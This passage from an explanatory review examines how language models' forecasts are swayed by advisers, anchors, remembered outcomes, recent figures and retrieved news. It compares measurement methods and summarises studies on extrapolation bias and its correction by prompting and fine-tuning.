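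The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and small random changes can produce huge weights when the two are close. It also assumes that good advice moves an estimate towards the adviser's number, which is not always right for probabilities. If two forecasters start from 50% and each reaches 80% from independent evidence, their combined forecast should be 94%, well above 80%.

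The first estimate must come from someone the adviser has not yet influenced. In a pilot study, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who had seen a simple, transparent model's earlier predictions gave first estimates closer to its next prediction, even before seeing it. The researchers then collected all the first estimates before introducing the model. With a language model, separate conversations keep the adviser from influencing the first estimate. Asking both questions in one conversation lets the model see its first answer, which affects its second. In Kumaran and colleagues' main experiment, Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden.

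An anchoring index compares two versions of the cue with each other:

Anchoring index = (answer after high anchor − answer after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) uses the median of 100 answers per anchor and reports that people typically score between 0.4 and 0.6. The random-number experiment replaces all four quantities in the index with their logarithms, which suits quantities without an upper limit. It then subtracts the index for the random number from the index for the reliable source to get a measure called source selectivity. This should be positive, because a model should give some weight to a reliable source and none to a random number. Without a control answer, the index cannot show which anchor shifted the answers. Model A's score of 0.27, for example, comes entirely from the low number.

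The change in the Brier score is the score with the cue minus the score without it, so a positive change means that the cue made the forecast worse. *Investigating the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Prompts* (Sun and Kok, 2024) used a similar but simpler measure on question-answering tasks, the difference in accuracy between an unbiased prompt and the same prompt with a misleading sentence at the end. Such measures show whether a cue made the results worse, but they can miss a large shift that happened to go in the right direction.

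The last measure is the distance between the model's revised forecast and a Bayesian benchmark, the forecast that follows from probability theory given the starting forecast and the strength of the evidence. With this adviser, model A should have moved from 80% to 73%, and model B from 90% to 86%.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Paired shift | −20 points | −20 points |
| Log-odds shift | −0.98 | −1.35 |
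| Weight of advice | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Anchoring index | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Expected change in Brier score | +0.011 | −0.029 |
| Distance from own Bayesian forecast | 13 points too low | 16 points too low |

All the measures except the anchoring index refer to the adviser's prediction of a fall. B is more easily influenced than A when measured by log-odds, the anchoring index or the Bayesian benchmark, but less easily influenced when measured by weight of advice. B's Brier score even improves, because its initial 90% was too high and its overreaction to a weak adviser happened to bring it close to the correct 73%. A researcher who reported only scores would conclude that the adviser had helped B, and would miss that B gives weak advice more than three times the weight it deserves on the log-odds scale. If the source's accuracy is known, the most informative pair of numbers is the log-odds shift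 and the warranted shift. If it isn't, the paired shift with both cues and a neutral source is about the best measure available.

### Two Bayesian benchmarks

Kumaran and colleagues based their benchmark on the adviser's stated accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100% in steps of ten points. They took the model's initial confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two possible answers, rescaled to match how often it was right. They then divided the actual change in confidence by the change that Bayes' rule prescribes. Model A above would score about 2.7, since it moved 20 points where 7 were warranted. The ratio is undefined for an adviser with 50% accuracy, because the prescribed change is zero. The models they tested gave much more weight to advice that contradicted them than to advice that agreed with them, a pattern that Bayesian updating does not produce.

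Most quoted experts come without a stated accuracy. Atwell and colleagues get around this by taking the benchmark from the model's own answers. They asked for the probability of an outcome X, and then for the probability of some piece of evidence E if X were true and if it were false. Bayes' rule gives the forecast that these answers imply once E is known:

P*(X|E) = P(E|X)P(X) / [P(E|X)P(X) + P(E|not X)(1 − P(X))]

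If a model gives X a 60% chance, and gives E a 50% chance if X is true and a 25% chance if X is false, then its forecast for X after learning that E happened should be 75%. An answer of 85% would be 10 percentage points too high. One of the three tasks was a kind of forecasting, in which the model predicted how a partly shown conversation would end. The other two concerned moral judgments and cultural norms.

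Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite this work as defining sycophancy as a departure from Bayesian rationality and as showing that models over-update towards users' beliefs. The original results are less uniform. The user's opinion moved all six untuned models towards it, more than a stranger's opinion did. But when the models gave a single answer per question, it changed their typical (root-mean-square) error by only between -0.03 and +0.06. With no opinion in the prompt, the models' probabilities were already so inconsistent with one another, with errors between 0.20 and 0.45, that the user's opinion made little difference to the total error.

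Atwell and colleagues also report that the opinion increased the error when a model's forecast was already above its benchmark and mostly reduced it when the forecast was below. This was almost inevitable, because raising a forecast moves it further from a benchmark below it and usually closer to one above it. A more serious limitation is that the benchmark stays the same when the prompt adds an opinion. This amounts to assuming that the opinion has no evidential value, which would be wrong for a user who knows the subject.

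### Judging by the outcome

Suppose the adviser is right 90% of the time and predicts a fall. The warranted forecast of a rise drops from 80% to 31%. In 31 of 100 such cases the share rises anyway, and the model's Brier score in those cases is 0.48, compared with 0.04 if it had ignored the adviser. Someone who looked only at those 31 cases would see a model repeatedly misled by authority. Over all 100 cases, following the adviser improves the mean score from 0.46 to 0.21.

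Following a good expert is therefore not a bias just because the expert turns out to be wrong, and ignoring a bad expert who turns out to be right does not show skill. Because the BBI counts only mistakes, readers can confuse a wrong forecast with a biased one. Judging fairly requires either the expert's record up to the date of the forecast or a large set of cases chosen without regard to their outcomes.

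### Models that already know the outcome

Lookahead bias is economists' term for the advantage a model has when it remembers an outcome from its training. It can distort measurements of a cue's influence as well as of accuracy. A model that has learned that a share rose may disregard an expert who predicts a fall, and so appear unaffected by authority. A control prompt doesn't solve this, because the remembered outcome affects the answers both with and without the cue.

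Researchers often tell a model not to use what it learned about events after a given date. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) checked whether such instructions work. They gave models the Federal Reserve's interest rate, US economic growth and inflation, and asked for the value of one of them a year later. One prompt was dated May 15, 2005 and told the model to use no knowledge from after May 15, 2002, apart from the figures supplied. A second prompt had the same instruction and figures but was dated February 15, 2030. A model that followed the instruction would have no other information about conditions in either year, so the two prompts should produce the same range of forecasts.

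They repeated this for 80 quarterly dates from May 2005 to February 2025 on three open models from 2025: Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1. They collected 100 forecasts for each date and prompt version. All three models failed on all three economic variables, even after a strict correction for the number of dates tested. The gaps were largest around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic.

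In November 2008, for example, growth was 0.8%, inflation 3.7% and the interest rate 1%. When given the real date, the models mostly treated these figures as the start of a recession and gave low forecasts. When given the fake date, their answers put more weight on inflation and their forecasts were higher. DeepSeek's explanations for the real date sounded like ordinary economic reasoning and did not always mention actual events, so reading them would not have exposed the problem.

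A second test moved the knowledge limit forward to the forecast date, so in the example above the model could use anything from before May 15, 2005. The models failed again, but here part of the difference may come from what Eliseev and Seleznev call context bias. For dates covered by its training data, a model can draw on much more background than the prompt contains, such as recent policy decisions and the public mood. It won't have that background for events after its release, so its past accuracy may overstate its future accuracy even if no outcome has leaked. In forecasts dated May 2021, all three models used background on the COVID-19 shock to interpret the figures. Some answers also clearly leaked later events. In a forecast dated August 2008, Qwen3 referred to the sharp fall in oil prices "in late 2008 and early 2009".

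Context bias also affects how far a cue shifts a forecast. A sentence about a recent bank failure may hardly change the forecast of a model that was trained on many articles about it, but could change it a lot if the failure happened after training.

Eliseev and Seleznev discuss the limits of these tests. The tests assume that a model has no other reason to answer differently for 2030 than for 2005. Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the month in the prompt, although large differences remained when both dates fell in the same month. A model might also misread "today" in the first test as the limit of the knowledge it may use. A model fails if there is a clear difference on just one of the 80 dates, so the result does not show how much leaked knowledge improved the forecasts.

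### Keeping the outcome out

One remedy is to anonymise the data by removing the company's name, replacing dates with labels such as "quarter 1" and perhaps rescaling prices, so that the model cannot match the case to anything it has read. Using a fake date is a mild version of this. Eliseev and Seleznev searched the fake-date answers for mentions of the pandemic and found almost none in cases from before May 2020. This is encouraging, but leaked knowledge can affect a forecast without appearing in the explanation. Unusual figures can also identify a case, since few quarters combine an interest rate of 1% with inflation of 3.7% and almost no growth. Anonymising also removes background that a forecaster could legitimately use, and a test of authority bias has to keep the expert's name.

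Asking about events that happened after the model was trained is safer. Eliseev and Seleznev count from the model's release, because the training cutoff that developers state is often not when the model's knowledge actually ends. They consider this method correct but note that few economic figures have been published since recent models came out.

That shortage mainly affects the Brier score. In the invented example, the adviser's prediction of a fall worsens A's score by 0.011 on average, but on any single question the score changes by +0.12 or −0.28, depending on the outcome. A researcher would need about 1,070 independent questions for the average change to be two standard errors from zero. The other five measures don't need outcomes, so a researcher can add a cue to questions about next year and compare the answers today, when there are no outcomes yet to leak.

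## Recent numbers and the projection of trends

The recency prompt in Xiao and colleagues' stock experiment contained a sentence about the latest outcome. Many forecasting prompts give only figures, such as a year of monthly returns. A model can still give the last figure too much weight, but a control prompt without that figure is little help in detecting this, because removing it changes the data and may rightly change the forecast. Economists instead estimate how strongly the forecasts depend on each past value and compare this with how strongly the real outcomes depended on it. All the main experiments in this section ask for forecasts, though some use artificial series.

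### Weights on past values

The usual method is a regression. With 12 months of returns in the prompt, it has the form

Forecast = a + b₁ · (latest return) + b₂ · (return before that) + … + b₁₂ · (oldest return)

The regression finds the weights that most closely reproduce the forecasts over many cases. If b₁ is 0.4, a share that gained 10 percentage points more last month gets a forecast that is 4 points higher. The researcher then runs the same regression with the actual next return in place of the forecast. If b₁ is zero there, last month's return did not help predict the next one, and all 4 points are overextrapolation.

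The weights can show two separate faults. A forecaster who puts the same positive weight on all 12 months projects the trend too far but does not favor recent months. Recency bias in the narrower sense means that the forecaster's weights fall off faster with age than the real ones do.

The benchmark weights are estimated with hindsight, and they are imprecise because returns are so noisy. Hindsight is less of a problem with shares than with most series. Economists have known since at least 1990 that shares with high returns over a few weeks tend to do slightly worse afterwards, so a forecaster in 2016 could have used that knowledge.

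### Rankings and return forecasts

Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns*, used GPT-4o to rank shares from 1,283 contests held in 2016 and 2017 on Forcerank, a website where people ranked ten shares by how well they expected them to do over the following week. For each contest, they gave GPT-4o the ten shares' returns over the previous 12 weeks, without company names or dates, and asked for a ranking. In one version of the regression, they converted all the returns to ranks from 1 to 10 to put forecasts and outcomes on the same scale.

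| Weight on a share's rank in | People's forecasts | GPT-4o's forecasts | Real outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latest week | 0.30 | 0.91 | −0.02 |
| The week before | 0.04 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Two weeks before | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.02 |

GPT-4o came close to copying last week's ranking. The 12 past rankings explain 84% of the variation in its answers but only 10% of the variation in people's, partly because people also knew the companies and the news. For the real outcomes, the weight on the latest week is indistinguishable from zero. The reversal appears when Chen and colleagues use percentage returns, and it comes from the second, third and fourth most recent weeks. GPT-4o's main mistake was therefore to treat last week's ranking as a good guide when it was uninformative. Its average confidence in its rankings was 73%.

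A forced ranking may exaggerate the bias. Even someone who knows that last week's returns predict nothing must put the ten shares in some order, and last week's order is as good as any. The weight of 0.91 describes how GPT-4o ranked the shares, but doesn't measure how far apart its forecasts for the first and last shares would have been. Shares that it ranked higher did slightly worse afterwards, but the relationship was statistically significant only in some of the regressions that also controlled for company characteristics.

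Forecasts of the return itself avoid this problem. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Zhenyu Gao, Wenxi Jiang and Yutong Yan gave Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, a share's returns over the past 12 months and asked it to forecast the next month's return. They again left out names and dates. Their test covers 51,724 forecasts for companies in the S&P 500 between January 2016 and December 2024.

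In the forecasts, the latest month had a weight of 0.394, the month before had 0.111, and each of the older months listed had less than 0.04. In the real returns, the latest month had a weight of −0.048, barely distinguishable from zero. A share that had gained 10 points more last month therefore got a forecast about 3.9 points higher, although its next return was on average about half a point lower, a gap too large for a forced choice to explain.

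Chen and colleagues also varied the contest prompt to see what the effect depended on. When the prompt gave returns as percentages, an extra percentage point in the latest week moved a share up GPT-4o's ranking by 0.39 places, compared with 0.03 places for the week before.

| Version of the prompt | Places gained per extra point in the latest week |
|---|---|
| 12 weeks of returns | 0.39 |
| 24 weeks of returns | 0.34 |
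| Same figures, described as quarterly changes in cash flow | 0.39 |
| Returns plus market and accounting data | 0.37 |
| Price charts in place of figures | 0.06 |

The cash-flow version has no correct answer, since the figures were actually stock returns. But GPT-4o treated quarterly cash flows and weekly share returns alike, and nothing suggests that they persist to the same degree. When the prompt used charts instead of numbers, the model's weights declined much more gradually. The latest week accounted for about 20% of the sum of all 12 weights, compared with 74% with numbers. The researchers note that weekly returns are hard to read off a chart of daily prices, so the charts may simply have made the latest week less visible.

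The latest week's effect is unlikely to come from GPT-4o remembering the outcomes. The researchers built further contests from randomly chosen shares, some from before and some from after the model's training data ended, which they date to December 2023. The effect was 0.23 places per point in the earlier contests and 0.26 in the later ones.

In a separate test on the market as a whole, GPT-4o received 12 monthly returns of the S&P 500 and predicted whether the market would go up (scored 1), stay level (0) or go down (−1) over the next six months. Across 438 months from 1987 to 2024, an extra percentage point of return in the latest month raised the score by 0.09. The forecasts put positive weight on all 12 months, but none of those monthly returns was significantly related to the actual six-month return.

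Three other models gave similar results on this question. The latest month's effect was 0.09 for OpenAI's o1-preview, 0.11 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.12 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini, the newest of the four, also weighted the recent past most heavily, with about 40% of its total weight on the latest month, compared with 23% for GPT-4o.

### Series with a known persistence

Nobody knows the true relationship between past and future returns, so some researchers generate series for which they do. The simplest is a first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1). With an average of zero, it is

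xₜ = ρ · xₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Each value is a fraction ρ, called the persistence, of the previous one, plus a random shock ε. The best forecast of the next value is ρ times the latest. After a value of 30, the best forecast is 0 if ρ is 0, 18 if ρ is 0.6, and 30 if ρ is 1.

Chen and colleagues repeated the market question with artificial monthly returns whose persistence ranged from −0.9 to 0.9. At 0.9, a month one point above average raises the expected total return over the next six months by 4.2 points. At 0 it has no effect, and at −0.9 it lowers the expected return by 0.2 points. But the effect of an extra point on GPT-4o's score hardly changed, from 0.066 at a persistence of 0.9 to 0.064 at 0 and 0.059 at −0.9.

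Twelve figures are too few to estimate the persistence precisely, but a persistence of −0.9 is easy to see because the series jumps from one side of its average to the other almost every month. If GPT-4o had relied on general knowledge of the stock market instead of the pattern, the weight should have been close to zero.

The AR(1) test by Gao and colleagues follows an experiment that Afrouzi and colleagues ran with people and published in 2023. Qwen3-32B saw 40 values of a series and forecast the next two. It then saw the next value and forecast again, and so on. This produced two forecasts for each value, one made two steps ahead and a newer one made one step ahead. The difference between them is the forecast revision, and it should reflect what the model learned from the value in between. The measure of overreaction is the coefficient b in

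Actual value − newer forecast = a + b · (newer forecast − older forecast)

If a forecaster responds to new information by the right amount, the remaining error is unpredictable and b is zero. If b is −0.3, the outcome after an upward revision of 10 is on average 3 below the new forecast, because the forecaster revised the forecast too much.

Qwen3-32B's coefficient was negative and statistically significant at all six levels of persistence. It moved steadily toward zero, from −0.456 at persistence 0 to −0.260 at persistence 1. People show the same pattern, overreacting most when the series is least persistent.

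However, the coefficient b is a poor guide to the size of the mistake. At persistence 0, the best forecast is always the average and never needs revising. A short calculation (not in the paper) shows that b is then −0.5 for any forecaster whose one-step and two-step forecasts vary equally widely, whether they vary by 2 points or by 20. Random inconsistency also makes b negative, because a forecast that is too high by accident creates both an upward revision and an error in the opposite direction.

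The spread of the forecasts is more informative. The next table compares the standard deviation of Qwen3-32B's one-step forecasts, before and after the fine-tuning described below, with the value from the AR(1) formula.

| Persistence | Correct spread | Original model's spread | Fine-tuned model's spread | Original b | Fine-tuned b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18.9 | 4.0 | −0.456 | −0.073 |
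| 0.2 | 4.1 | 21.1 | 6.1 | −0.448 | −0.059 |
| 0.4 | 8.7 | 21.3 | 9.5 | −0.365 | −0.068 |
| 0.6 | 15.0 | 24.9 | 14.8 | −0.362 | −0.045 |
| 0.8 | 26.7 | 34.5 | 25.9 | −0.315 | −0.003 |

(At persistence 1 the series wanders without limit, so there is no fixed correct spread.)

The original model's forecasts varied about as much as the series itself, which has a standard deviation of 20 at persistence 0 and 33 at persistence 0.8. One would expect this from a forecaster who assumes that the next value will be roughly the same as the last, an assumption that is right at persistence 1 but badly wrong at persistence 0.

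The wording of the question may have encouraged this. Gao and colleagues asked for the predicted change from the latest value, not the next value itself, to imitate how people start from the last point on a graph. An answer of "no change" then gives the latest value full weight. They did not report a version that asked for the next value directly, so how much the wording contributed is unknown.

### Results that point the other way

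*Behavioral Economics of AI* reports better results on a similar AR(1) task. Bini, Cong, Huang and Jin told the models that the series was a "stable random process", showed them 40 past values and calculated the persistence implied by their forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which the researchers class as smaller models, forecast as if the series were more persistent than it was. The larger GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro came closer to the true persistence.

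The same large models also did well on ten questions about beliefs from the psychology literature, four of which concern overextrapolation. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, while its predecessor, Gemini 1.0 Pro, answered two correctly. These results are less convincing than those from newly generated random series, because the questions come from well-known papers and the answers may have been in the models' training data.

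Overextrapolation does not clearly disappear as models get larger. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a later and more capable model than Gemini 1.5 Pro, had the largest latest-month weight of the four models in the market test. The tasks differ in ways that could matter, since one prompt calls the series a stable random process and the other presents stock returns and asks which direction the model "feels" the market will take. Nobody appears to have given both prompts to the same set of large models.

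A third study found errors in both directions. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeated an experiment on forecasting from 2011 with language models in place of people. It measures the reaction to new data by a smoothing factor, α:

New forecast = old forecast + α · (latest value − old forecast)

The correct α is 0 in the stable setting, where every fluctuation is temporary, and 0.94 in the unstable one, where most changes last. People reacted too much in the stable setting, with an α of 0.59, and too little in the unstable one, with an α of 0.89. The language models erred in the same directions, but all of them reacted less than people did, so they were closer than people to the correct forecast in the stable setting and further from it in the unstable one.

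These results are consistent with each other if the weight models give the latest value depends too little on how persistent the series is. Such models overreact when changes in a series fade quickly and can underreact when changes last. Telling them to discount recent figures in general would reduce the first error but worsen the second. Changes in stock returns fade quickly, so researchers who mostly study returns will keep finding that models overweight recent values.

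None of these studies tested a leading model from 2026, and no published test of one on these tasks has been found. The newest models they tested are Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, both from 2025. Current systems can write and run code, which would let them estimate a series' persistence before forecasting it. A new test would need to compare their forecasts with and without code execution.

### Correction by prompt and by training

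Chen and colleagues tried four additions to the market prompt. Without any of them, an extra point in the latest month raised GPT-4o's score by 0.092.

| Addition to the prompt | Effect of an extra point in the latest month |
|---|---|
| None | 0.092 |
| Think step by step | 0.091 |
| Analyze the data and consider an appropriate model | 0.076 |
| Consider human biases and avoid them | 0.097 |
| Summary of Greenwood and Shleifer's findings on investors' expectations | 0.062 |

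The general advice to avoid human biases did not reduce the effect. The best addition, which cut it by about 30%, explained that investors often expect recent returns to continue and that their expectations are poor predictors. It also asked the model to consider whether the pattern was likely to reverse or persist. GPT-4o then followed the trend less, but its preference for the latest month changed little. The weights on older months fell too, so the latest month's share of the total weight only went from 23% to 20%. The researchers measured the effect on extrapolation only with the market question. They also added the three general instructions to a prompt that asked for a single stock's return next month, where GPT-4o was too optimistic. Its forecasts were still 0.56 to 0.87 percentage points above the stock's past average, compared with 0.61 points without any addition.

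Gao and colleagues got a similar result with Qwen3-32B. Telling the model it was a "sophisticated rational investor" raised the weight on the latest monthly return from 0.394 to 0.430. A paragraph that defined extrapolation bias and told the model to avoid it cut the original weight by about 40%, to 0.234, but the correct weight was close to zero. In the AR(1) test, the same warning reduced the bias most where it was smallest. The coefficient shrank from −0.260 to −0.150 at persistence 1, but only from −0.456 to −0.438 at persistence 0.

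They then trained the bias out by fine-tuning, continuing a finished model's training on a smaller set of examples. Each example paired a prompt of the usual kind with the answer the model should have given. For the AR(1) task, they generated 128 new series at each of the six levels of persistence, about 30,000 examples in all. The target answers were the mathematically best forecasts, which exclude the random noise in the actual outcomes.

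For stock returns, nobody knows the best forecast, so the target was the return that followed. A single month's return is mostly luck, but the luck averages out over many thousands of examples. The researchers trained the model on examples from 2001 to 2011, used 2012 to 2015 to decide when to stop training, and tested the model on 2016 to 2024.

Qwen3-32B has 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and changing all of them is expensive and can damage the model's other abilities. The researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters as they are. Parts of a language model multiply their input x by a large table of parameters, W. LoRA adds a correction made from two much narrower tables, A and B:

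Output = Wx + BAx

As an illustration, if W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million parameters. If A has 16 rows and B has 16 columns, together they contain 160,000, or 0.6% as many. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves as it did before training. Training changes only A and B. Afterwards, the researcher can add BA to W, and the model runs as fast as the original. The training cost a few hundred dollars.

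In the AR(1) test, the coefficient ranged from −0.073 to −0.003 and was no longer statistically different from zero at any level of persistence. The spread of the one-step forecasts also came close to the correct values in the table above, which is better evidence that the model had learned to account for persistence.

The two-step forecasts improved less. At persistence 0 they should all be zero, but they averaged 6.0 with a standard deviation of 12.1. When two-step forecasts vary much more widely than one-step forecasts, the coefficient b moves towards zero, so at low persistence it makes the correction look more complete than it is.

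For stock returns, fine-tuning changed the weight on the latest month from 0.394 to −0.120, so the model now forecast lower returns for recent winners. Real returns in the test period also reversed, but the fine-tuned model's weight was more than twice the actual −0.048. Reversals may have been stronger in the years used for training. Fine-tuning also made the forecasts slightly useful. Shares with higher forecasts went on to earn more, whereas under the original model they had earned less. The fine-tuned model's forecasts explained only about 0.1% of the variation in returns.

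The fine-tuned forecasts were also too optimistic, averaging 2.9% a month compared with actual returns of 1.1%. The original model's average had been correct. This error would mislead anyone who took the forecasts at face value, though it would have little effect on choosing between shares.

The method requires access to the model's parameters and either correct answers or a large set of past outcomes to train on. The researchers trained and tested on prompts of the same form, so their results don't show whether a model corrected on stock returns would also stop overextrapolating from inflation figures or opinion polls.

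### Where the tendency comes from

The models in these experiments gave the latest figure too much weight even though none of the basic prompts stressed it. A sentence like the one in Xiao and colleagues' recency prompt may therefore amplify an existing tendency. Testing this would require comparing forecasts of the same series with and without the sentence, which neither Chen and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues did.

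Lack of knowledge does not seem to be the cause. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o which biases affect investors who use past returns, it listed extrapolation bias and recency bias, among others. It could also summarize the evidence that short-term returns reverse. But when they asked it to explain its market forecasts, it mostly cited recent positive returns and upward momentum.

Both research teams suspect that the bias comes from the training data. Financial journalism, analysts' reports and investment forums are full of claims that recent performance will continue, and a model trained to predict such text could learn to make similar claims. Gao and colleagues add that the people who rate answers in later stages of training may share the bias and reinforce it. These explanations are plausible, but neither team tested them.

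The success of fine-tuning does not establish where the tendency came from, because changing the parameters would change the forecasts whatever the source. The weak effect of the prompts is also limited evidence, because a better prompt might work. A direct test would compare a model before and after the stages that use human ratings, or train two small models on the same text, one with financial commentary and one without.

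Some results suggest a cause that is not specific to finance. GPT-4o extrapolated just as strongly when the prompt described the figures as cash flows, and Qwen3-32B overreacted to artificial series. Adjacent numbers in ordinary text, such as populations or prices in successive years, are usually similar. A model trained to continue text might repeat the last number for that reason alone, even if it learned nothing from investors' opinions.

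The order of the figures may also explain part of the latest return's large weight. Chen and colleagues' prompt described the returns as running from the oldest week to the newest, so the latest figure was probably also the last one the model read for each share. Listing the newest return first would easily separate the effect of position from that of recency, but neither team reports having done so.

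## Recent news and its place in the prompt

The effects of date and position are easy to confuse in a prompt with news articles, as they are in a list of returns. Many forecasting systems search for articles about a question and add them to the prompt, a step called retrieval. One test that attributed recency bias to retrieved news put all of the news at the end of the prompt.

### Forecasts with and without news

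Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gathered about 10,000 questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, dated January to July 2025. They removed unsuitable questions, such as one about a daily coin flip, and kept 392. They then tested four models on 150 of these, 25 in each of six categories. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the open model DeepSeek-R1.

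Each model answered every question twice, with a yes or no and a confidence between 0 and 1. The first prompt contained the question and its date. The second added up to ten news snippets from before that date. (The search also returned some later articles, which could give away the outcome, and the researchers removed them.)

Four models and six categories give 24 comparisons. With news, the Brier score improved in 12, worsened in 11 and stayed the same in one.

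| Category | Models with a better Brier score | Models with a worse Brier score | Average accuracy without news | Average accuracy with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 0 | 4 | 63% | 49% |
| Finance | 3 | 0 | 47% | 59% |
| Geopolitics | 2 | 2 | 85% | 80% |
| Politics | 2 | 2 | 67% | 68% |
| Sports | 4 | 0 | 52% | 59% |
| Technology | 1 | 3 | 68% | 58% |

GPT-5, the newest of the four models, improved with news in every category except entertainment, going from 94 to 99 correct answers on the 150 questions. The other three models each got three to six fewer right with news than without. GPT-5's gain was small, so it only weakly supports the idea that better models make better use of news.

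With 25 questions per category, a single answer changes a model's accuracy by four percentage points. In the two largest changes, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 17 correct answers to 10 in entertainment, and GPT-4.1 rose from 10 to 17 in finance. The sample is too small to establish whether the differences between categories are real.

### The index and the tariff

Karkar and Chopra also read the models' reasoning to find out why news had made some answers worse. Their example of recency bias is a question dated June 11, 2025, on whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on June 13. The model gave this a 34% chance without news and a 54% chance with it. The question resolved no, so the news turned a correct answer into a wrong one and raised the Brier score from 0.12 to 0.29. Karkar and Chopra concluded that the latest headlines had overwhelmed the model's prior view.

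The full answers in their appendix suggest a different explanation. Without news, the model had no information about the index's current level, so it estimated the chance at about 10% if the index was at 5,800, 25–40% if it was between 5,900 and 5,980, and 50–65% if it had already reached 6,000. It rated a level below 6,000 as more likely and gave a final forecast of 34%. The news snippets then showed that the index had just returned to 6,000. Based on the model's earlier estimates, the forecast should have risen to around 50% or higher, and it rose to 54%.

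That was probably still too high. The index had to rise 0.8% from 6,000 in two days. If daily moves have a standard deviation of 1% (assumed for illustration), the chance of a gain at least that large is about 28%. But the model had overestimated the chance of such gains before it saw any news, so recency bias need not be the cause.

Karkar and Chopra attribute the mistake in their tariff example to trust in rumor. The question, dated April 11, 2025, was whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. They describe a model that answered no without news but switched to yes after reading headlines that a rise to 150% was "likely". The age of the headlines hardly matters for this mistake, because a report that a government may do something is weaker evidence than an official decision, however recent the report is.

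The logged answers don't match the description, however. The model answers no both times, and its probability of a yes rises from 12% to 42%. Karkar and Chopra also blame headlines from late April and May, which should not have been in the prompt because they came after the question's date. In the logged reasoning, the model cites reports that tariffs had already reached 125% or even 145%. Without news, it had treated a tariff above 150% as an extreme step, so these reports were a good reason to raise its forecast, though perhaps not by 30 points.

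Newer models discount hearsay to some extent. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested this on everyday inferences rather than forecasts. Each model read a short scenario, then a sentence that made some conclusion more or less likely. The prompt introduced that sentence either as something the model had "learned" or with the words "Someone said that". Across 15 set-ups, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the sentence moved the probability by 16 to 29 points in the expected direction. In 13 of them, the hearsay wording reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points. It is unclear whether this discount is large enough, because the data set records only which way each sentence should move the answer, not how far.

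In a third example from Karkar and Chopra, the news was about the wrong subject. The question was whether applications to a program called MATS would open in March. After the model was given news about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, it changed its answer from yes, which was correct, to no.

All three diagnoses rest on what the models wrote about their own answers, and those accounts may omit what influenced the answers. To isolate recency bias, the researchers would have had to change how recent the snippets appeared while keeping their content the same.

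### Scores that cannot match the answers

Some of the published Brier scores are also impossible if each probability agrees with its yes-or-no answer. GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right without news. When an answer is right, its probability is at most 0.5 away from the outcome, so it adds at most 0.25 to the total. A wrong answer adds at most 1. The highest possible Brier score is therefore

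0.88 · 0.5² + 0.12 · 1² = 0.34

Karkar and Chopra report 0.40. With news, GPT-4.1 got 76% right, which gives a ceiling of 0.43, and they report 0.46.

The likely explanation is that some confidences were scored for the wrong side. The Brier formula uses the probability of a yes, but in the S&P example without news, the log records 0.66, the model's confidence in its answer of no. Used unchanged, that number would give this correct answer a score of 0.44 instead of 0.12. In the MATS example, the model wrote 0.65 for its answer of no, but the log's summary has 0.35, the probability of a yes, so someone seems to have converted the number there but not in the S&P example. The error would most worsen the score of a model that often answers no, confidently and correctly.

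Accuracy does not depend on these confidences, so it is the safer measure. It rose with news in 10 of the 24 comparisons, fell in 12 and stayed the same in two. GPT-5's accuracy rose in four categories and fell in none. The overall effect of news is therefore still mixed when measured by accuracy, but the individual Brier scores are not very reliable.

### What any article does to a forecast

Another weakness of comparing prompts with and without news is that added text can change a forecast whatever the text's date. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, mainly studied fabricated news, but they also ran ordinary forecasts as a baseline, using 500 ForecastBench questions and real articles from the 60 days before each forecast.

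For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, adding news raised the Brier score from 0.159 to 0.250. It also raised the average forecast from 33% to 49%, although only 15% of the questions resolved yes, so the average error grew from 0.18 to 0.34. The Brier score equals the variance of the errors plus the square of the average error. That square rose by 0.083, which accounts for about nine tenths of the increase in the score.

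The articles made the model slightly better at giving higher probabilities to questions that resolved yes than to those that resolved no. Its main mistake was to treat coverage of an event as a sign that the event would happen. When most questions resolve no, this mistake turns many correct answers into wrong ones. A reader of the model's reasoning could easily mistake it for recency bias.

Lu and Zhang ran two controls that Karkar and Chopra did not report. They added five balanced articles per question to the pool of news, which raised Qwen's average forecast by another 3.6 points. They also ran the same forecasts twice with different random seeds and found that the two runs differed by 6 points on average, with about 12% of the forecasts crossing the 50% line by chance. Karkar and Chopra used a setting that reduces this variation, but some of the switches they found may still have been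 unrelated to the news content.

Small models may be unusually bad at using news. On the Prophet Arena benchmark described in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), adding news improved the average Brier score across the models tested, but the benefit varied by category and some individual forecasts got worse. Jhang describes a 2025 study, EvolveCast, in which Yuan and colleagues collected models' forecasts before and after a news item for 1,613 question-news pairs. They concluded that the models changed their forecasts too little, although, according to Jhang, their main text does not directly compare the size of the changes with those of human forecasters.

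### Separating date from position

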